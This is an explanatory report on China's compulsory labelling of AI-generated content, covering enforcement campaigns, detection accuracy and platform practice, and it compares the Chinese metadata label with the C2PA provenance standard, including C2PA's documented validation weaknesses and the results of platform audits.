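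In May, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a drive to get short videos tagged properly. From 14 June, platforms made "contains AI-generated content" one of six compulsory tags, according to the commentary *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026) on the state portal China.com.cn. CAC announced that by 10 July the platforms had corrected or added tags about 1.275 million times, roughly five times the number of videos they removed. It did not say how many of these changes concerned AI, and all the examples it published were staged scenes that their makers had passed off as real, such as a single father delivering takeaways with his child or a motorist rescuing a stranded bride and groom.

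The two summer totals for AI misuse also cover more than labelling. They come from a campaign that began in April 2026. Poor labelling was one of four main targets in the first phase, and Jiangsu province invited the public to report it. The second phase, with the 5.61 million items, concentrated on harmful content, which can break the rules even when it is correctly labelled. CAC described seven groups of offenders, including accounts that distorted classic novels, faked disaster scenes or posted disturbing videos for children, and none of the seven was about missing labels.

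A case published on 15 September gives companies a better idea of what inspectors look for. A firm in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that offered AI chat and image generation. The Cyberspace Administration of China found no explicit labels, no implicit labels in the metadata and no explicit labels on exported content, and ordered the mini-program offline. HexCode (2026), a pseudonymous writer on Chinese data law, advises companies in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* to inspect exported files as well as the screen, which is sensible given these findings. HexCode also warns that labelling failures may lead directly to removal. That goes a little further than the case supports, because the firm had also skipped a compulsory security assessment.

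CAC published that case in a batch of ten. Six of the ten companies and institutions were fined, all for failures in security or in handling personal data. The Sichuan firm was not fined, but losing the whole service may well have cost it more than a fine would have.

This appears to be the latest published case centred on labels as of early December 2026. On 24 November, the Ministry of Public Security later publicised ten related cases involving AI-generated rumours, according to Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). In one, a suspect had faked a video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing in Zhangjiajie. These cases concern the rumours and the panic they caused, whether or not the content was labelled.

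### Missed AI videos and wrongly flagged human work

OCPL's mid-2026 assessment is the fullest outside account of how companies and users behave. Its author, Zilan Qian, drew on the legal texts, company announcements, other people's research and some personal browsing. In early June, after the new campaign had started, Qian still found many unlabelled videos on Rednote and WeChat's video channels that were clearly made with AI. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk had found the same on Rednote in February. Both found violations easily, but neither used a random sample, and browsing identifies only videos that look AI-generated, so their findings can't be used to estimate what share of AI videos lacked a label.

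The assessment compares the 960,000 items CAC removed with the more than 130 million videos uploaded in China every day. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 960,000 appears to be the total from the April–June 2025 campaign, before the Measures applied, and the daily uploads include ordinary videos that need no label.

Platforms also flag human work as AI. OCPL describes Rednote and Weibo users who complained about labels on text they had written themselves, and digital artists who livestreamed their drawing to prove they had made it. Again there is no count of these errors, but Rednote receives over 9 million posts a day. If 8 million of them were human-made and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, that would be 80,000 wrong notices a day.

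Partly edited images are particularly hard to detect. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% on real images that AI had partly changed. Detectors trained on one model's images can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models.

### Why there is no required accuracy

No binding rule specifies how many AI-generated files a platform must catch, or how many human-made ones it may wrongly flag. Article 6 of the Measures prescribes what a platform must do when it detects traces of AI, but not how thoroughly it must look for them. The Measures leave technical detail to the standard, which covers only the labels. CAC did not explain the omission in its Q&A.

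There are probably technical reasons for this. A required accuracy of 90%, say, would mean little unless the regulator also specified the test files, since the same detector can score 91% on one set and 55% on another. The set would also need constant updating as new generators appear. And a single percentage wouldn't distinguish between missing AI content and wrongly flagging human work. A platform can catch more AI content by lowering its threshold for suspicion, but it will then wrongly accuse more artists. OCPL considers full accuracy infeasible and suggests aiming for a tolerable level of AI disinformation instead.

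TC260's practice guide on detection gives advice but sets no threshold. The draft covered how to design, develop, use and test detectors for text, images, audio and video, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). It also covered algorithms, processes and how to package a detector as a service, and was meant to help platforms identify the "suspected" content in the third row of Article 6. OCPL finds the guide notably vague. Following it could help a platform show that it made a reasonable effort, but ignoring it is not itself a violation.

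### Whether layered duties and campaigns work

The official case for the system is that several parties share the work, so one can catch what another misses. An app store may notice that a provider has left out the label, and a platform may detect AI-generated content that a user didn't declare. The China.com.cn commentary presents the compulsory tags as a move from punishing people afterwards to stopping unlabelled content before it spreads. Li Ya, a lawyer quoted by China Daily, argues for campaigns on the grounds that AI changes faster than legislation and regulators can aim a campaign at new problems.

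Xinhua's February article has the most favourable figures. In the first four months, major AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and leading platforms put notices on more than 220 million. A compliance rate cannot be calculated from these figures without the number of items that should have had labels. The gap between the two figures does not measure failure either, because most chatbot answers never reach a social network. Xinhua also cites a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which found that the average time needed to trace responsibility in one cross-border investigation fell from 72 hours to 12. This is the best evidence that the metadata helps investigators, though it comes from a single investigation. The team also found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content rose by nearly 40%, which is harder to interpret because users may now also doubt things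 that are true.

Critics reply that the layers are less independent than they look. A platform's strongest check relies on the provider's metadata, and a person who deliberately removes that metadata is unlikely to declare the content, which leaves only the detector, the least reliable layer. Xinhua reporters found people openly selling tools and services for removing AI labels, despite the ban in Article 10. Shen Yulin of the Gansu provincial computing centre told Xinhua that content one platform flags can pass on another because their standards and detection abilities differ. Jiang Yanshuang, a researcher at Beijing Normal University, called most platforms' regulatory technology fragile and asked for clearer technical specifications.

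OCPL adds that a platform's business can matter as much as the law. From January to April 2026, Rednote dealt with over a million cases of AI misconduct, including more than 800,000 AI-run accounts. It had its own reason to act, because people use the site to talk to other people. A platform that earns its money from traffic may be more tolerant. In OCPL's view, the campaigns mainly remind companies that the regulator is watching and keep violations at a level it can accept. Events in 2026 fit this view fairly well. Companies changed their procedures soon after CAC acted, as with Rednote's tags and Huawei's reviews, but Qian could still find unlabelled AI videos in June just by scrolling.

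## How the Chinese label differs from C2PA

The best-known counterpart to the Chinese label outside China is C2PA, an open specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA's records, also known as Content Credentials, can be used for ordinary photographs as well as AI-generated content. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign photographs with them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

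### How C2PA signs a file

C2PA (2026) describes the design in version 2.3 of its specification, and version 2.4 followed in April 2026. The basic unit is the manifest, a signed record that normally sits inside the file. If company A's generator makes the picture of the flooded street, A's software can create a manifest in five steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file. One could state that an AI model created the picture, and another could hold a small preview image.
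2. It computes a hash of the file's bytes and adds this as a further assertion. The hash ties the manifest to this particular file.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the owner of the key, in this case A.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the file.

When someone edits a picture, the editing software adds a new manifest to the existing ones, according to C2PA's implementation guidance. The new manifest can refer back to earlier manifests, and it needs a new hash because the edit has changed the file's bytes. The earlier manifests remain as history, but only the newest one has a hash that can match the current file.

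A program called a validator verifies the signature, recomputes the hash and checks who issued the certificate. C2PA maintains a trust list of approved issuers for this purpose, and a second list for services that issue timestamps. The lists matter because anyone can make a key and a certificate with any name on it.

### What a valid manifest proves

A valid C2PA manifest shows that the signed record and the hashed parts of the file have not changed, and that someone with a certified key signed the record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a manifest cannot reveal unrecorded edits or establish that the scene is real. C2PA does not aim to do this, and its guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad".

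Even C2PA's narrower guarantees have gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and tested several validators. C2PA lets software leave parts of a file out of the hash, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS location. The researchers changed the location in a signed Pixel photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced a timestamp, and no validator detected the change.

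C2PA validators don't have to check whether an issuer or manufacturer has revoked a certificate. Nikon revoked the Z6 III's certificate in November 2025 after a photographer showed how to make the camera sign an AI image. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. Validation results can also change over time. Under the C2PA specification, a manifest with a trusted timestamp can remain verifiable indefinitely, but a signed image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

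Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of its security goals and is not ready for journalism or legal evidence. That verdict is harsh, because C2PA still makes forgery much harder than an unsigned text record does. The underlying cryptography is sound. Most of the faults lie in the validation rules and in what the signature covers, so later versions could fix them. Version 2.3 adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

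The trust list also treats a carefully secured camera much like an ordinary app. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reported that C2PA was defining security levels for certificates, but that there was still no guidance on how those levels should affect what users see.

### The two designs side by side

| Point | Chinese metadata label | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To flag AI-generated content and identify the companies involved | To record the origin and edits of any file, including real photographs |
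| Legal force | Compulsory in China | Voluntary unless another rule requires it |
| Who writes the record | Generation providers and distribution platforms, though nothing technical stops others | Anyone with suitable software, but validators trust only certificates from listed issuers |
| Whether tampering shows | Only if a company adds optional security data | Yes, in the signed record and the hashed parts of the file |
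| History | One record, probably with only the latest platform | A manifest for each step in software that supports C2PA |
| Label for viewers | A separate explicit label, if the public might be confused | Not required |
| If there is no record | The platform relies on the user's declaration or signs of AI | No conclusion follows |

The last row is less clear-cut in practice. Every generation provider in China has to write the AIGC field, but metadata is easily lost, so a picture without the field may still have come from a Chinese AI service. A missing C2PA manifest is even weaker evidence of a picture's origin, because most cameras and editing programs never add one. The main difference is that a Chinese platform still has duties when the metadata is missing.

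The two systems' different purposes also lead to different kinds of abuse. The Chinese Label field has no value for a real photograph, so someone who wants to pass off an AI picture as real has to delete the record. C2PA can support a claim that a picture came from a camera, which is useful to a newspaper but also gives forgers a reason to fake that claim.

### One picture in both systems

Suppose A puts both records into the picture of the flooded street, along with the visible words "AI生成". A designer then crops the picture in an ordinary editing program. If the program copies the metadata, the AIGC field still correctly identifies A, but it has no place to record the crop.

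If the designer's program supports C2PA, it adds a manifest that lists the crop, and a validator can then show both A's work and the designer's. If the program simply copies A's manifest, the hash no longer matches the file, and the validator reports the same mismatch for this honest edit as it would for a deceptive one. The Chinese record is too simple to be used to detect the crop.

The designer next uploads the picture to platform B, whose software discards all metadata, including both records, when it compresses images. If B operates in China, Article 6 of the Measures requires it to write a new AIGC record into the compressed file. The words "AI生成" remain in the picture unless the crop removed them.

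C2PA does not require this of B. Even if B kept A's manifest, compression would change the file's bytes, so they would no longer match the hash in the manifest. B would have to sign a new manifest with its own certificate.

C2PA offers a way to find a lost manifest. An invisible watermark in the picture can point to a copy kept in an online repository, or a content fingerprint can be used to find that copy. C2PA calls a manifest with this kind of backup a durable Content Credential. This is an advantage over the Chinese standard, which has no common method for looking up a lost record. However, the backup is optional, and it works only if the watermark or fingerprint survives and the checker searches the right repository.

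Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a flood could use a metadata editor to copy AI provider A's AIGC record into the photograph. The platform will then probably tell the public that the photograph is AI-generated, unless A has used the optional security data to tie the record to its own picture and the platform checks this. A's logs may not settle the matter quickly, because the copied item number is real. A would have to compare the photograph with the picture it originally made under that number.

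The forger can also copy A's C2PA manifest, but its hash will not match the photograph. Signing a new manifest as A requires A's private key. The forger can sign one with a home-made certificate instead, but its issuer will not be on the trust list. The remaining risks are that a trusted tool signs something false, as the Nikon camera did, or that a validator still accepts a stolen key.

### Both records in one file

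A single file can hold both records. In a JPEG, the AIGC field is normally stored in the XMP metadata, whereas C2PA uses a separate container format called JUMBF.

GB 45438-2025 does not mention C2PA, so it is slightly unclear whether a file may carry both the Chinese label and a C2PA manifest. Clause 6.1(c) allows an AI-generated file to keep only one implicit label in its metadata. The standard defines a label broadly, as information that shows content to be AI-generated. Read literally, this could include a C2PA manifest that says an AI model made the picture. But clause 6.1(b) requires the implicit metadata label to follow the AIGC format, so the limit most likely applies only to AIGC records. It would then prevent two AIGC records from contradicting each other and would not affect C2PA.

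The order in which companies write the two records matters, because a later AIGC entry normally invalidates the C2PA manifest. If a company writes the AIGC field first and then signs the manifest, the C2PA hash can cover the field and protect it. But when a platform later adds its own name and number, as Chinese law requires, it changes bytes that the company has hashed, and a validator will report that the file no longer matches the manifest.

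B can avoid this by adding its AIGC details first and then signing a new manifest that refers back to A's. The new hash matches the file B publishes, and A's manifest remains as a record of the file's history. This also solves the compression problem, but a Chinese platform would have to support a foreign-led specification that Chinese law does not require.

A could instead leave the AIGC field out of its hash. C2PA defines the excluded part by its position in the file, so A would also have to reserve enough space for B's entry to keep the bytes after it from moving. Anyone could then change the AIGC field without C2PA detecting it, just as the researchers changed the Pixel's GPS location. Although neither system requires it, A could put a copy of the original AIGC values in a C2PA assertion so that a checker could detect any change.

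Formal work to make the two records compatible is at an early stage. World Standards Cooperation (2025), an alliance of three international standards bodies, lists C2PA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) as participants in a collaboration on standards for authentic media. The collaboration began in 2024 and provides a forum for discussion, but not a conversion table for the AIGC field.

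Part of such a table would be easy to write. C2PA uses an IPTC vocabulary that already includes a term for AI-generated images, which corresponds well to a Label value of 1. The values 2 and 3 are harder to match because platforms use them when they are uncertain. A converter could also copy A's name from a C2PA certificate into the AIGC field, but it could not supply the item number if A had never assigned one.

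### Whether platforms keep and show C2PA data

Nine platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for signals such as metadata watermarks and Content Credentials to detect AI content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). In tests since late 2025, the platforms have often missed or discarded these signals.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. One video cannot give a reliable failure rate, but the same result on eight platforms is unlikely to be due to chance.

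A larger audit by the online publication Indicator in October 2025 covered 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about a third. TikTok labelled content from its own tool but none of the other AI videos. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, acknowledged that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

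By March 2026 the results had improved somewhat. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some of these failures cannot be attributed to C2PA, because Meta's generator did not seem to attach C2PA data. It used IPTC's unsigned metadata instead, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

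In their September 2026 experiment, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube.

Six of the ten AI tools attached C2PA data that a validator could read. In total, platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads from those six tools (74%) and 8 of the 21 from the other four (38%). This suggests that C2PA data helps, but several of the six tools also added watermarks that a platform might have detected. Kling and HappyHorse, the two tools whose files had the AIGC field, used no C2PA data, and platforms labelled only 4 of their 11 uploads. TikTok says it reads C2PA data, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, which contained it.

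In the posts that the researchers downloaded, TikTok had consistently added new C2PA data about its own AI labels, and YouTube had added C2PA data in some cases. This is progress since the Washington Post test, but TikTok's new record does not restore the original manifest's information about how the file was made and edited.

### What each design does best

The Chinese record does not require a certificate, a private key or a place on a trust list. The law requires generation providers to write the record and platforms to check for it, so neither has to wait for the other to see a commercial advantage. The visible label also reaches people who never open a validator. Voluntary promises look weak by comparison. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that the outlet's results showed tech companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

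Many companies don't mark content when they generate it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and only 8% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. A legal requirement doesn't guarantee labels, since researchers still found unlabelled AI videos on Chinese platforms in 2026, but it gives a regulator grounds to act.

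C2PA is more useful than the Chinese label in disputes over a file's origin. A newspaper accused of publishing an AI picture can produce the camera's signed manifest and a list of later edits, which the AIGC field can't provide. A company accused of making a fake can point out that its signature is missing or that the hash doesn't match. These benefits require every program that handles the file to support C2PA, and validators to check for revoked certificates.

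The EU is moving closer to a compulsory version of this approach. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required machine-readable marks on AI output and disclosure of deepfakes, though existing systems have a four-month grace period for the marking requirement. The accompanying code of practice calls for signatories to use both signed metadata and invisible watermarks, and IPTC (2026) says C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata.
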